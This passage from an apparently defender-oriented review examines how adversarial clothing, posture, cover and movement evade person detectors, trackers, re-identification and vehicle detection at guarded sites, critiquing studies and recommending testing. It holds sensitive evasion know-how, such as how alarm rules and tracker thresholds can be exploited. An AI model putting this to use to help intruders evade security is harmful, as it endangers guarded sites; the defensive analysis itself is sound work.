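These scores mean little outside their own study. The 2021 generator patches scored 14% in Lin and colleagues' study and 59.6 in Lapid and colleagues', and *AdvART* (2023) reports 47.75 for them on a scale from 0 to 100. Much of the difference could come from the scales. If every rater gave a patch 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, the mean rescaled to 0–100 would be 33, but a yes-or-no question might produce no votes for "natural".

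The studies also used few patterns. Lapid and colleagues tested three patches per method, and the three from the 2021 generator scored 25, 54 and 100. That 75-point spread is far larger than the 13-point gap between the generator's average and the average for their own method. The rescaling probably gave the best patch 100 and the worst 0, since a score of exactly 100 would normally require all 40 people to give the top rating. If so, a score of 100 doesn't mean that a patch looked completely natural.

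Hu and colleagues' study is the most relevant to clothing because its raters saw pictures of T-shirts instead of isolated patches. The camouflage scored nearly as well as one of the two ordinary textures. However, all eight shirts were shown on the same page, and several loud ones may have made the camouflage look more ordinary than it would have alone.

*MVPatch* (2023) varied the weight its method gave to naturalness. As the naturalness score rose from 35.6 to 81.0, the attack became weaker. Feedback from 20 participants suggested that people saw little improvement above a score of about 75, so a designer would gain little by giving up more attack strength to exceed it.

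People noticed the alteration least often in *IAP* (2025), where 28 participants with a machine-learning background compared altered pictures with clean ones. They identified the altered picture only 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an older method. But the IAP patch is a faint change to a digital image, and it would probably be lost when printed on fabric that folds and filmed by a security camera.

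Some papers make claims about human observers without testing them on people. *MAGIC* (2024) uses a language model to score how natural each patch looks. In *VFACamou* (2026), Yan, Liu and colleagues try to deceive people as well as detectors, and state that their clothing reduces human detection rates. Their evidence on appearance is a colour-similarity score, which rose from 64.2% to 75.3% when they added a penalty for unnatural colours and contrast.

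*Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (2022) measures "fooling human eyes" by the mean squared difference between the pixels of a simulated person and those of the background. A lower score is supposed to mean better camouflage, but this can be wrong. Suppose the background is a random mix of black squares (value 0) and white squares (value 100). A plain grey figure of value 50 differs from every square by 50, so its score is 2,500. A figure covered in its own random black and white squares matches the background half the time and differs by 100 the other half, so its score is 5,000. The grey figure gets half the score, although its outline would be obvious and the other figure would be hard to find.

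### Looking ordinary and being hard to see

A natural-looking shirt makes its wearer less suspicious, but no harder to see. In a busy entrance hall, guards see hundreds of people and may pick out the one in a strange shirt. In an empty strip between two fences, guards have reason to respond to anyone they see, so a natural-looking shirt gives an intruder no advantage with them.

None of the ratings above measures whether a guard would notice someone. Raters looked at a clear picture, knew that something about it might be odd and had no other work to do. An operator may have dozens of small, moving pictures to watch and nothing to find for most of a shift. When a person is only 28 pixels tall, their shirt may be too small on the screen for the operator to judge whether it looks odd.

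Some tests in vision science come closer to the guard's task. In *Visual search for people wearing protective clothing in a forestial environment*, Oswald and Einhäuser (2026) studied which clothing best protects people from hunting accidents. They showed 16 observers photographs of forests and asked them to report whether a person was present, as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy. Reaction times and miss rates depended on what the person wore, though a plain hat made no detectable difference to errors. The study suggests that clothing can affect whether an observer sees a person at all. A loud adversarial pattern might therefore make its wearer easier to notice, a little like a safety vest, but the study did not test adversarial patterns.

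In another experiment, *Repetition Is the Feature Behind the Attentional Bias for Recognizing Threatening Patterns* showed people wearing floral, camouflage, plain and other clothes at various distances in a picture of a crowded airport terminal. *Developing and Evaluating a Target-Background Similarity Metric for Camouflage Detection* recorded how often people found camouflaged targets and how long they took. Researchers could use the same methods to test adversarial clothing, with operators watching live or recorded video, but no one appears to have published such a test. Until someone does, claims that a garment would or would not alert a guard are guesses with only weak support from the rating studies.

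### The garments of 2026

Several designers now present adversarial clothing as a protest against surveillance or as fashion. The artist Simon Weckert made a button-down shirt with blurry, flower-like shapes in green and pink. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes testing it for 404 Media in front of a camera whose software drew a box marked "PERSON". The box disappeared both times Koebler held up the shirt and came back in between.

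Weckert designed the shirt in response to the police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy subway stop in Berlin, but this demonstration used a camera connected to a large video screen. It shows that the pattern can suppress a detection, but not that it would do so on the police system. Holding up the shirt also makes evasion easier than wearing it, because the pattern faces the camera with few folds and the shirt covers part of the body. Repeating the demonstration with an ordinary floral shirt held in the same position would show how much of the effect came from the pattern.

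Many other garments aim to confuse facial recognition, including the prints by the Leipzig label Urban Privacy described in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026). Even if they work, a person detector may still draw a box around the wearer, and that box is enough to trigger an intrusion alarm. The experts Yaacov cites caution that the effect of such clothing varies with the surveillance system and the conditions. A demonstration like Weckert's is therefore a good reason for a site to test its own cameras, but it cannot replace that test.

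Guards could also infer less about a wearer's intentions from a strange pattern if anti-surveillance clothing became fashionable. Nick Tidball, a co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, expects it to become mainstream as soon as a celebrity wears it to a major event. If that happened, detectors would also miss more visitors and employees who weren't trying to evade them.

### When software decides who looks

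An adversarial pattern does not hide its wearer from a person who is already looking. But at a site where software chooses which pictures operators see, the pattern can keep an operator from seeing the wearer, and this may matter far more than how strange the clothes are.

Suppose the software alerts an operator to 95% of people in ordinary clothes but only 20% of people in adversarial clothes. Without an alert, the operator happens to be watching the right camera 5% of the time. When the operator looks, they notice a person in ordinary-looking clothes 90% of the time and a person in loud clothes 99% of the time.

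| Clothing | Operator looks | Operator looks and notices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial, natural-looking | 24% | 21.6% |
| Adversarial, loud | 24% | 23.8% |

In this example, the missing alerts lower the chance of noticing the intruder by more than 60 percentage points, and the loud pattern raises it by only two. If the operator watched the right camera half the time even without an alert, the chance of noticing the intruder would rise to about 59% in loud clothes and 54% in natural-looking ones. A site therefore gains much more from giving people reasons to look that do not depend on the detector, such as patrols, scheduled camera checks and alarms from other sensors, than from relying on an intruder's clothes to look odd.

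## Do posture, cover and movement defeat person detectors?

A person detector can miss someone who wears no computed pattern. It learns from labelled photographs that mostly show people upright and in plain view. A person who is partly behind a wall, very small in the picture or in an unusual posture may look too different from those examples to get a high score. This can happen by accident, and an intruder trying to cause it would not need software or a copy of the detector.

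### What the training pictures leave out

*HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) cites an estimate that about 85% of the people in COCO, the dataset many public detectors train on, are upright. Footage from a working site can be even less varied in posture. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) studied detection for robots that work among construction crews in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*. Kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers made up 10.5% of the people they kept from outside sources of construction images, but only 0.95% of those they kept from their company's own cameras.

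Automatic labelling may make these postures rarer still in training data. The pipeline that Agarwal and colleagues examined estimates where each person's joints are and discards people whose joints it cannot place with confidence. Four checks suggested that people in low postures passed this filter only 26% to 66% as often as everyone else. The team has not confirmed the checks by hand on the discarded examples, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They recommend keeping good boxes for detector training even when the joints are unclear, which would take very little extra work.

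### Eight Marines and one sensor

*Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes the best-known failure of this kind, which Task & Purpose retells in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a system to warn a squad when people approached. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the sensor without being detected.

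The DARPA system detected none of the eight Marines who tried to evade it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two others hid under a cardboard box. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* adds that the sensor stood in the middle of a roundabout and that its algorithm had learned to detect people walking.

The story rests on the recollection of one DARPA official, Phil Root. The press accounts give no date for the trial and do not identify the detector or its confidence threshold. Task & Purpose's headline calls the system a security camera, but the article does not specify what kind of sensor it used. The accounts also do not report how often the system detected people who walked up to it normally that day, so it may have worked badly in general.

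Even with a baseline, the trial could not give a general failure rate. Eight misses in eight independent attempts would mean a true miss rate of at least 69%, with 95% confidence. But two pairs of the eight Marines moved together, so there were at most six separate approaches, which lowers the bound to 61%. That bound would apply only to this system, in this place, against people who had probably spent six days watching engineers train it. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved a lot since then.

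The trial is better evidence about training data, because the system had learned from people walking and failed when people didn't walk normally. Recent experiments have reproduced that failure under controlled conditions.

### How much does cover matter?

Cover has to hide a lot of the evidence that a person is present before a detector misses them, because it only removes evidence, whereas a computed pattern adds evidence that no one is there. In the simplified detector described earlier, hiding both the legs and the torso lowers the confidence only from 0.95 to 0.50.

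Detectors miss many more people when much of the body is hidden. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) tested one on KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. The detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. The hidden pedestrians were somewhat farther away on average, which may explain a little of the difference.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of them on average. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a lower-body joint was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose.

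The last figure, 4.7 points, shows little about what happens when an object covers the whole head, so it is weak evidence against Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that detectors depend heavily on the head. The study also counted a joint as hidden when the person's own body blocked it, so anyone facing away from the camera had hidden eyes. Detectors found people facing away slightly more often than people facing the camera. The lower-body figure has a similar problem, because an obstacle that hides someone's ankles often hides their knees and hips too.

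*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates people hidden by objects from people hidden by other people. A camera on a fence line will mostly record people hidden by objects, while one at a busy gate will mostly record people hidden by each other, so one overall figure for hidden people may not describe either camera's performance well.

These benchmarks also leave out many of the people a perimeter camera must detect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues included only pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall. With the wide-angle camera described earlier, a standing person falls below that height at about 28 metres, and a crouching person half as tall at about 14 metres.

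### Is it the posture or the size?

A crouching person takes up fewer pixels than a standing one, so a detector could miss them because of their size rather than their posture. Agarwal and colleagues used simulation to separate the two explanations. They placed the same computer-generated workers in the same construction scenes, first standing and then in postures taken from real footage. A small YOLO11 model detected 54.6% of the standing workers and about 37% of those in the other postures.

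The team then resized the figures of 130 workers who were clear of other people and the picture's edges. For these workers, the change of posture had lowered recall by 29 points. Shrinking the standing workers to the height of the posed ones lowered recall by about 12 points, while enlarging the posed workers to standing height recovered only about 5. Height therefore explains less than half of the loss, and most of the loss comes from the body's changed outline or from how much of the body is visible.

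The exact figures depend heavily on this detector, which the team had retrained on only 200 photographs. Replacing the computer-drawn people with different ones, also standing, changed its recall by 17 points, as much as changing posture did. A second detector of a different type also did 14.7 points worse on the new postures, so the finding that they reduce detection is more reliable than the estimate of how much.

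Large detectors can still detect people well in at least some unusual postures. Ono filmed one person moving through extreme postures and tested several public models without retraining them. The largest YOLOv5 model had an AP of 97.8 in ordinary scenes and 97.6 in this footage, while the smallest fell from 86.4 to 76.2. Ono used a confidence threshold of 0.01, far lower than a security system would normally use, so some of the large model's detections may have scored too low to raise an alarm in such a system.

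The same study reports a much larger drop, to 53.6, for the largest model in simulated rescue scenes. The targets in those scenes were clothes lying on the ground with nobody in them, so the drop does not show that the model fails to detect people.

### How far does more training data close the gap?

Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026), in *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, directly tested the effect of training data. They recorded people standing, walking, sitting and lying down, then trained ten detection methods with and without the examples of people lying down. All ten use LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance, and some add ordinary or thermal cameras.

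AP for people lying down was 0.3 or lower for every method without those examples, and ranged from 1.6 to 23.8 with them. With the examples, the method with the best overall score reached 18.4 for people lying down, compared with 68.0 for people walking. Removing the examples lowered that method's overall AP only from 65.4 to 62.4, so a buyer who saw just the overall score would hardly notice that the detector had become nearly useless for people lying down.

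These results probably overstate how often a detector would fail to trigger an alarm. A detection counted only if its three-dimensional box overlapped the real one by at least half. A detector trained without examples of people lying down might put an upright box in roughly the right place, which could still trigger an alarm. Unfamiliar posture also can't explain the whole gap between 18.4 and 68.0, because the same method scored only 22.6 for people standing still.

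*Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) reports a much more encouraging result. After retraining, its small YOLO11 model found 98% of people in normal postures and 96% of people in abnormal ones, such as lying or sitting on the floor. The test was small, with 360 people in indoor pictures. Precision was also lower for abnormal postures (86% against 95%), which could mean more nuisance alarms at a guarded site.

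| Detector and training | Ordinary posture | Less common posture |
|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues' best method, no examples of people lying down | AP 69.3, walking | AP 0.2, lying |
| The same method, with those examples | AP 68.0, walking | AP 18.4, lying |
| Agarwal and colleagues' YOLO11, retrained on 200 construction photographs | 54.6% found, standing | About 37% found, working postures |
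| Indoor YOLO11, retrained for abnormal postures | 98% found | 96% found |
| Ono's largest YOLOv5, public version | AP 97.8, ordinary scenes | AP 97.6, changing posture |

Training on the missing postures clearly helps, and it may nearly eliminate the gap indoors at close range. The evidence is weaker for outdoor scenes with distance and cover, which are more like what a perimeter camera records.

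Retraining can also look more successful than it is. Khoshkdahan and colleagues retrained a small YOLOv12 model on street pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.25, a hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 32.7 percentage points before retraining and by 20.9 points afterwards. But the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%, so the gap must have narrowed partly because the detector missed more people whose ankles were visible.

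With no threshold, the overall miss rate fell from 5.9% to 3.4%. The retrained model evidently found more people but gave many of them lower confidence scores. A site that retrains its detector should therefore choose its threshold again, and check the miss rate for each group of people as well as the gap between groups.

### Testing with people who do more than walk

Testers of older intrusion sensors already assume that an intruder may not walk upright. A microwave sensor, for example, sends a beam across the ground, and a person close to the ground may disturb less of it. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a manual for sites licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), includes a test that uses an aluminium sphere in place of a crawling person, as well as low-posture tests for other sensors.

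The Home Office's i-LIDS benchmark once tested video analytics in a similar way. Its guide says that any person present in the sterile zone, an area where nobody should be, counts as an alarm. The footage labels distinguish ordinary walking from eight other ways of moving. They also record distance, weather and distractions such as foxes, so testers could find out in which conditions a system failed as well as how often.

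A new international standard could bring such tests back. *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2026) covers the testing and grading of video analytics. It includes tests for intrusion detection, and its difficulty levels account for night, vibration and obscured views. However, the i-LIDS sterile-zone scenario is in an informative annex, so it isn't binding. A site that buys a graded product should ask which postures and movements the test included.

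NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found that the third revision of its nuclear guidance on perimeter alarms was technically out of date and did not cover new technologies that need different acceptance tests. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* then proposed a fourth revision for public comment.

Camera analytics need the same variety of tests as other intrusion sensors, and arguably more repetition. Engineers can often predict a microwave sensor's weak points from its beam. A neural network's weak points depend on its training data, so testers can find them only by trying many behaviours, including some that the vendor did not use in training. A software update can move these weak points without visibly changing the camera, so testers need to repeat the tests after each update.

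Testers should report the detection rate separately for each type of behaviour, whatever rate the site requires. Suppose 90 of 100 test crossings involve ordinary walking, and the system detects 89 of those but only 4 of the other 10. It detects 93% of crossings overall, but 40% of those most like an intrusion. Each type of behaviour also needs enough trials. Detecting 30 out of 30 independent crossings shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 90%, but detecting 3 out of 3 shows only that it is above about 37%.

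As with patterned clothing, the tests should count alarms over complete crossings. Someone who moves slowly stays in view longer, so the detector has more chances to find them. But many systems also filter objects by size or shape, often to ignore animals, and a badly set filter can discard a correct box around a crouching person and prevent the alarm. More training data would not help in that case, because the detector had already found the person.

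## Does evading detection also defeat tracking and re-identification?

If the detector misses a person in every frame, tracking and re-identification fail too, because both rely on the detector's bounding boxes. Few garments achieve this; with most, the detector still finds the wearer in some frames, and trackers can bridge the gaps. Other attacks confuse the person's identity without preventing detection, so an intrusion alarm would still sound, but an operator might follow the wrong person.

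### How boxes become tracks

Most trackers use a method called tracking by detection. The software keeps a track for each person, which records an identity number, a position and a speed. For each new frame, it predicts a box for each tracked person, then pairs the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes so that the total overlap is as large as possible. Some trackers also compare the appearance of the people in the boxes.

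This matching can fail without any attack. Suppose Ann and Ben pass close to each other and both change speed. Ann's new box has an IoU of 0.3 with her own predicted box and 0.5 with Ben's, while Ben's new box has an IoU of 0.4 with each. The correct pairing has a total IoU of 0.7 and the wrong one has 0.9, so the software swaps their identities.

Tracking and re-identification can fail in four ways, with different consequences for a site.

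| Failure | What goes wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| No track | The detector finds the person too rarely for a track to start | Alarm rules that depend on tracks stay silent |
| Broken track | The tracker loses the person, who reappears under a new number | Timers restart, so an alarm for staying 60 seconds in a zone may come late or never |
| Swapped identity | Two people exchange numbers | An intrusion alarm still sounds, but the operator may follow the wrong person |
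| False match | Software links pictures of two different people | A search of other cameras leads to the wrong person |

### From missed frames to a missed alarm

Suppose a person is in view for 30 frames and the detector misses them in 96% of frames, with each frame independent. The chance that it never detects them is 0.96 to the power of 30, or about 29%. If the miss rate is 80%, the chance is only about 0.1%, so a garment that hides its wearer in 80% of frames would almost always fail against an alarm triggered by a single detection.

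Many systems require several detections before raising an alarm, so that a single false box does not trigger one. If the alarm needs three detections in those 30 frames, the person also escapes when the detector finds them only once or twice. At a 96% miss rate, the chances of zero, one and two detections are about 29%, 37% and 22%, so the person escapes about 88% of the time. Requiring three detections instead of one therefore triples the chance of escape, even with the same detector and garment.

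In real video, misses come in runs of consecutive frames. As a simple model, suppose the 30 frames fall into three blocks of ten, and the detector either finds the person in all ten frames of a block or misses them in all ten.

| Miss rate and type of frames | Escape if the alarm needs one detection | Escape if it needs three |
|---|---|---|
| 96%, independent frames | 29% | 88% |
| 96%, blocks of ten | 88% | 88% |
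| 80%, independent frames | 0.1% | 4% |
| 80%, blocks of ten | 51% | 51% |

At an 80% miss rate, the chance of crossing without a single detection rises from about one in 800 to one in two, so assuming that frames are independent can greatly overstate how well a site is protected. The real garments that Zhou and colleagues tested show a similar effect. Their miss rates per frame and per video imply that a clip of about 180 frames gave the detector only about as many chances to detect the wearer as six independent frames would.

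Treating frames as independent can also underestimate the alarm rate. If the alarm needs ten detections in a row and the miss rate is 80%, it would almost never trigger with independent frames, but it triggers in 49% of crossings under the block model. A site therefore cannot work out its alarm rate from a published miss rate, even if it knows its own alarm rule.

### Preventing a track and breaking one

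*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examines the rules trackers use to start and end tracks in self-driving cars. It cites a recommended setting that starts a track after 0.2 seconds of steady detection and ends it after two seconds without a match. At 30 frames per second, that means six detections to start a track and 60 misses to end it.

These rules make it much easier to prevent a track than to break one. If a person is in view for ten seconds and the detector misses them in 80% of frames, independently, it will find them in six consecutive frames in only about 1.5% of crossings, so a track rarely starts. If they are already being tracked, the detector will miss them in 60 consecutive frames in fewer than one crossing in 10,000, so the track rarely breaks. Correlated frames make both events more likely, but preventing a track probably remains easier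 in many systems. Tracking is therefore more likely to succeed when a camera picks people up before they put on or activate a pattern than when they are already wearing it.

Jia and colleagues concluded that hiding an object from the detector would affect tracking only with a success rate above 98%, which no existing attack had reached. That figure comes from 59 misses in 60 frames, but it is not a strict threshold. Even at that rate, the tracker would see 60 consecutive misses, its two-second limit, only 36% of the time if misses were independent, while a much lower average can be enough if they are correlated. Nearly 40% of the clips of Zhou and colleagues' garments contained no detections. Each clip lasted about three seconds, longer than the two-second limit, but the team did not run a tracker on them.

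Trackers differ in how they treat low-scoring detections. ByteTrack, one of the two trackers attacked in *PapMOT*, also tries to match them to the positions it has predicted. A pattern that pushes a person's score just below the usual confidence threshold may therefore fail to break an existing track. Site operators should check whether their alarm rule counts low-scoring detections, and whether it counts predicted positions while the person is undetected.

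### Attacks on identity

Attacks can also target the tracker's matching step. Jia and colleagues digitally altered driving videos so that the detector missed a car and reported a false box slightly to one side. The track followed the false box and drifted away from the car. Altering three consecutive frames was enough nearly every time, while only hiding the car from the detector for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) used digital changes to make trackers confuse pedestrians whose paths crossed. Both methods change the video itself, which someone standing in front of a camera cannot do.

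*PapMOT* adapted this kind of attack to a printed patch. The patch lowers the detector's confidence score for the person carrying it and also produces a false "person" box that overlaps the real one. The tracker may then assign the person's identity to the false box and a new identity to the person.

Digital tests show how much this differs from hiding. On the MOT17 pedestrian videos, *PapMOT* scored 79.5 against ByteTrack on a measure based on the number of identity switches. The 2019 pattern by Thys and colleagues, designed only to hide people, scored 7.4. *PapMOT*'s patch scored 7.2 without the part of its objective that controls the false box.

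These scores do not show that ByteTrack kept following the people who carried the Thys pattern. A pattern that hid people perfectly would also score close to zero, because a person who is never detected causes no identity switches. The Thys pattern did much better on a measure that combines detection and tracking errors, with 61.4 against *PapMOT*'s 94.6.

The physical evidence for *PapMOT* is much more limited and consists mostly of demonstrations. In one, the tracker changed a pedestrian's identity within 30 frames. White, black and photographic boards of the same size did not disturb the tracker, which suggests that the pattern caused the change. Between them, three patches worked at distances from about 0.8 to 4.1 metres, and the one with the widest range worked from 1.2 to 4.1 metres. The patches generally had to be within about 15 degrees of facing the camera directly.

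Such a patch might matter at a busy entrance, where a camera is close and an operator wants to follow one visitor among many. It would be a poor choice for crossing an empty zone, because it creates extra "person" boxes and a single box may trigger an alarm. In one demonstration, the tracker treated a patch on its own as a person.

A tracker can assign one person's identity to another even without an adversarial pattern. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, tested whether one pedestrian could transfer their identity to another through movement alone. They filmed pairs of people from a rooftop and ran six trackers on the video. The attempts succeeded 0% to 45% of the time, depending on the tracker and how similarly the pair dressed. When people crossed paths without trying to transfer an identity, the same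 trackers confused them in 0% to 14% of cases.

Comparing appearance as well as position helped some trackers but not all. Deep OC-SORT and StrongSORT both compare appearance, but with similarly dressed pairs, Deep OC-SORT was fooled more often than any other tracker, at a rate of 45%, while StrongSORT was never fooled. In simulation, where a computer controlled one pedestrian and both looked identical, StrongSORT was fooled at a rate of 84%. Its perfect record on the rooftop therefore shows only that it resists improvised attempts by people.

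All these attempts need a second person nearby, and the detector still detects both people. They are a much greater threat to tracking someone through a crowd than to detecting an intruder at a fence.

### Matching people across cameras

A tracker usually loses a person who walks out of one camera's view. Re-identification tries to find them again on other cameras. A network turns each picture of a person into a long list of numbers, called an appearance vector, and learns to give similar vectors to pictures of the same person. The software often compares two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity,

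cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. An operator selects a picture of someone, and the system ranks stored pictures by their similarity to it. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person.

A conspicuous pattern could prevent a match between cameras, even though a striking shirt might be expected to make its wearer easier to find. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) printed the first patterns meant to do this in *advPattern*. They optimised each pattern so that the appearance vectors of images from different cameras differed as much as possible, while those from the same camera stayed similar.

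They had full knowledge of the re-identification model and tested five wearers at 14 positions, about 4 to 10 metres from a camera. The stored pictures came from their own set of 30 people on three campus cameras and from Market-1501, a public set of 1,501 people filmed by six cameras. The paper reports that rank-1 accuracy fell from 87.9% to 27.1%, but the 87.9% is the model's accuracy on all 30 people, not on the five wearers. At each position, the accuracy with the pattern and the reported drop add up to 100%, so the model had evidently matched these five people every time without it. The pattern therefore reduced accuracy by more than the reported figures suggest.

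The evidence is also limited because the 100 searches at each position effectively reflect only five people. Every position's accuracy is a multiple of 20%, as it would be if the model either always or never matched each wearer. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 80% between positions. In a separate test, patterns designed to imitate a chosen person made that person the top result in 47.1% of searches.

*Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (Su, Li and Gong, 2024) describes an attack on systems that match daytime colour pictures with infrared ones. The attack uses patterns that disrupt outlines and edges, which both kinds of camera record. In digital tests on two public datasets, SYSU-MM01 and RegDB, the patterns lowered four models' rank-1 accuracy from 47.5–91.1% to below 5%.

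They also made clothes for three people and searched for each of them among 20 people. Rank-1 accuracy fell from between 70% and 85% to zero, and the right person was among the top five results in only 5% to 15% of searches. Random guessing would have put the right person in the top five in roughly a quarter of searches, so the clothes seem to have pushed their wearers towards the bottom of the list. But the trial did not include new clothes with an ordinary pattern. Re-identification relies heavily on clothing, so part of the fall could have come from changing clothes alone.

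More recent work concentrates on attacking unknown models, but only digitally. In *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) targeted the features that describe a pedestrian's individual attributes. They report a 22.9% improvement over earlier methods when both the model and the dataset were new to the attack. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) pasted patches onto pictures from Market-1501 and tested them on a model they had not used to design the patches.

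| Test | Rank-1 accuracy before | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| *advPattern*, real clothes, known model | 100% (five wearers) | 27.1% |
| Su and colleagues, digital, four models | 47.5% to 91.1% | 0.9% to 4.6% |
| Su and colleagues, real clothes, three wearers | 70% to 85% | 0% |
| Claudel and colleagues, digital, unknown model, loud patch | 97% | 5% |
| Claudel and colleagues, digital, unknown model, natural-looking patch | 97% | 87% |

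The last two rows suggest a large trade-off between a patch's strength and its natural appearance. A random patch left rank-1 accuracy at 96%, and the natural-looking patch lowered the unknown model's accuracy by only nine points more. An operator who searched for someone wearing it would still usually see the right person first. Shrinking the patch can also weaken the attack. Claudel and colleagues found that mean average precision, which here measures how high all the correct pictures rank, could recover from 0.3% to 60% when the patch was three times smaller.

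*Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes defences for re-identification as scarce compared with attacks. A site can rely less on the software by recording the time and place of each sighting with the match. An operator can then reject a match that would have required someone to cross the site in two seconds.

### What overlapping cameras change

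A second camera covering the same area gives the detector another angle, and Nguyen and colleagues list multiple cameras among the main difficulties for a physical attack. *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting* (2021) distorted an existing patch to imitate different viewing angles. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023), Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues say that this patch lost effectiveness when the angle changed.

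Răduţoiu and colleagues then tested printed patches on three cameras at once. Using several cameras gave some protection against an older method, but a new method that optimised a patch for several viewpoints together was 11% more effective against the group. The set-up imitated a car, with the cameras side by side at the same height, so their views were much more alike than those of cameras on opposite sides of a yard. The patches were also designed to make the detector report a chosen object rather than miss a person. The study shows that having several cameras is not a defence in itself, but it does not show how much well-separated cameras would help a site.

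All three cameras ran the same detector, YOLOv3. A site that buys its cameras from one vendor is also likely to run the same detector on all of them. Suppose that three cameras each miss an intruder wearing an adversarial pattern on 40% of crossings. If their misses were independent, all three would miss on only 6.4%. Now suppose that the pattern defeats the shared model from every angle on 20% of crossings, and that on the rest each camera independently misses the intruder 25% of the time. Each camera still misses 40% overall, but all three miss on about 21% of crossings. Adding three more cameras of the same kind would lower that only to about 20%.

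Running a different detector on one of the cameras addresses this shared weakness but does not remove it, because patterns often transfer between models. Zhou and colleagues designed their physical garments against YOLOv3, but the garments still evaded Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, in 62.8% of frames. Widely separated views should also help, since most garments work least well from the side. As with paired thermal and visible cameras, both measures help only if a detection by any one camera is enough to raise the alarm.

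## Can vehicles and number plates be hidden from cameras at a gate?

A number plate identifies a vehicle in large characters, so software can usually match a vehicle across cameras more easily than it can match a person by their clothes. An attacker could try to prevent the software from detecting the vehicle or from reading its plate correctly. Public demonstrations in 2025 and 2026 reported some success with both, but on roadside cameras and downloadable software. A guarded gate is a harder target because the barrier stays closed until a guard or the system opens it.

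### From a vehicle to a match

Plate recognition usually takes four steps. A detector finds the vehicle, the software finds the plate on it, a network reads the characters, and the system looks up the number in a list. If the network reads each character of a seven-character plate correctly 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets the whole number right only 93% of the time.

The consequences of a plate-reading error depend on which vehicles are on the list. Roadside police cameras check for wanted vehicles, so a car with an unreadable plate drives on unnoticed, but at a gate that opens only for expected vehicles, the same car has to wait outside until a guard deals with it.

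| Step that fails | Result at a roadside camera | Result at a closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the vehicle | No record, and nobody knows to look | The vehicle is still waiting at the barrier |
| Finding the plate | A record without a number, or none | The barrier stays closed and a guard checks |
| Reading the characters | A missing or wrong number | A guard checks, unless the wrong number is on the list |
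| Looking up the number | Police may stop the wrong driver, or miss a wanted car | The barrier may open for the wrong vehicle |

### Hiding a car from above

Some of the most detailed research on hiding vehicles concerns cameras high above them. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested printed patterns on and around three real cars, which they filmed from a building at 40 metres and a drone at 60 metres. They note that earlier work on patterned cars had used only simulators or toy cars. Their tests were white-box attacks on a YOLOv3 model they had retrained on overhead images, and they optimised each pattern for the street or car park where they used it.

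Cars carrying a pattern kept only part of their usual objectness score, with averages ranging from 20% to 75%. A white car standing in the sun kept 29% in the street but 75% in the car park. The camera height and the pattern both differed between the two places, so the cause of this gap is unclear.

If a car that normally scores 0.9 keeps 75% of its score, it drops to 0.67, so a detector reports it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. If it keeps only 29%, it drops to 0.26, which is too low for either threshold.

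Du and colleagues also compared two layouts. In digital tests on the street scene, the first lowered objectness scores by 81% and the second by 71%. Outdoors, the second lowered scores more on both cars that carried both layouts. A defender who runs only digital tests could therefore prepare for the less effective layout.

Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (June 2026) takes its outdoor figures from Du and colleagues, whom its table credits, so it adds no new physical trial. Its most useful addition is a comparison with a random patch. In digital tests, the detector's mAP was 56.2 on unaltered pictures, 20.0 with a random patch on the car's roof and 6.0 with an optimised one.

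The random patch therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the fall. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns. Their other measure supports this better, because the random patch lowered objectness scores by 29% and the optimised patch lowered them by 73%. Neither measure shows how many cars a working system would miss at its own threshold. Simulated bad weather without a patch lowered mAP from 56.2 to 34.2. Operators of overhead cameras should find out how many vehicles the cameras miss in rain and fog before worrying about patterns.

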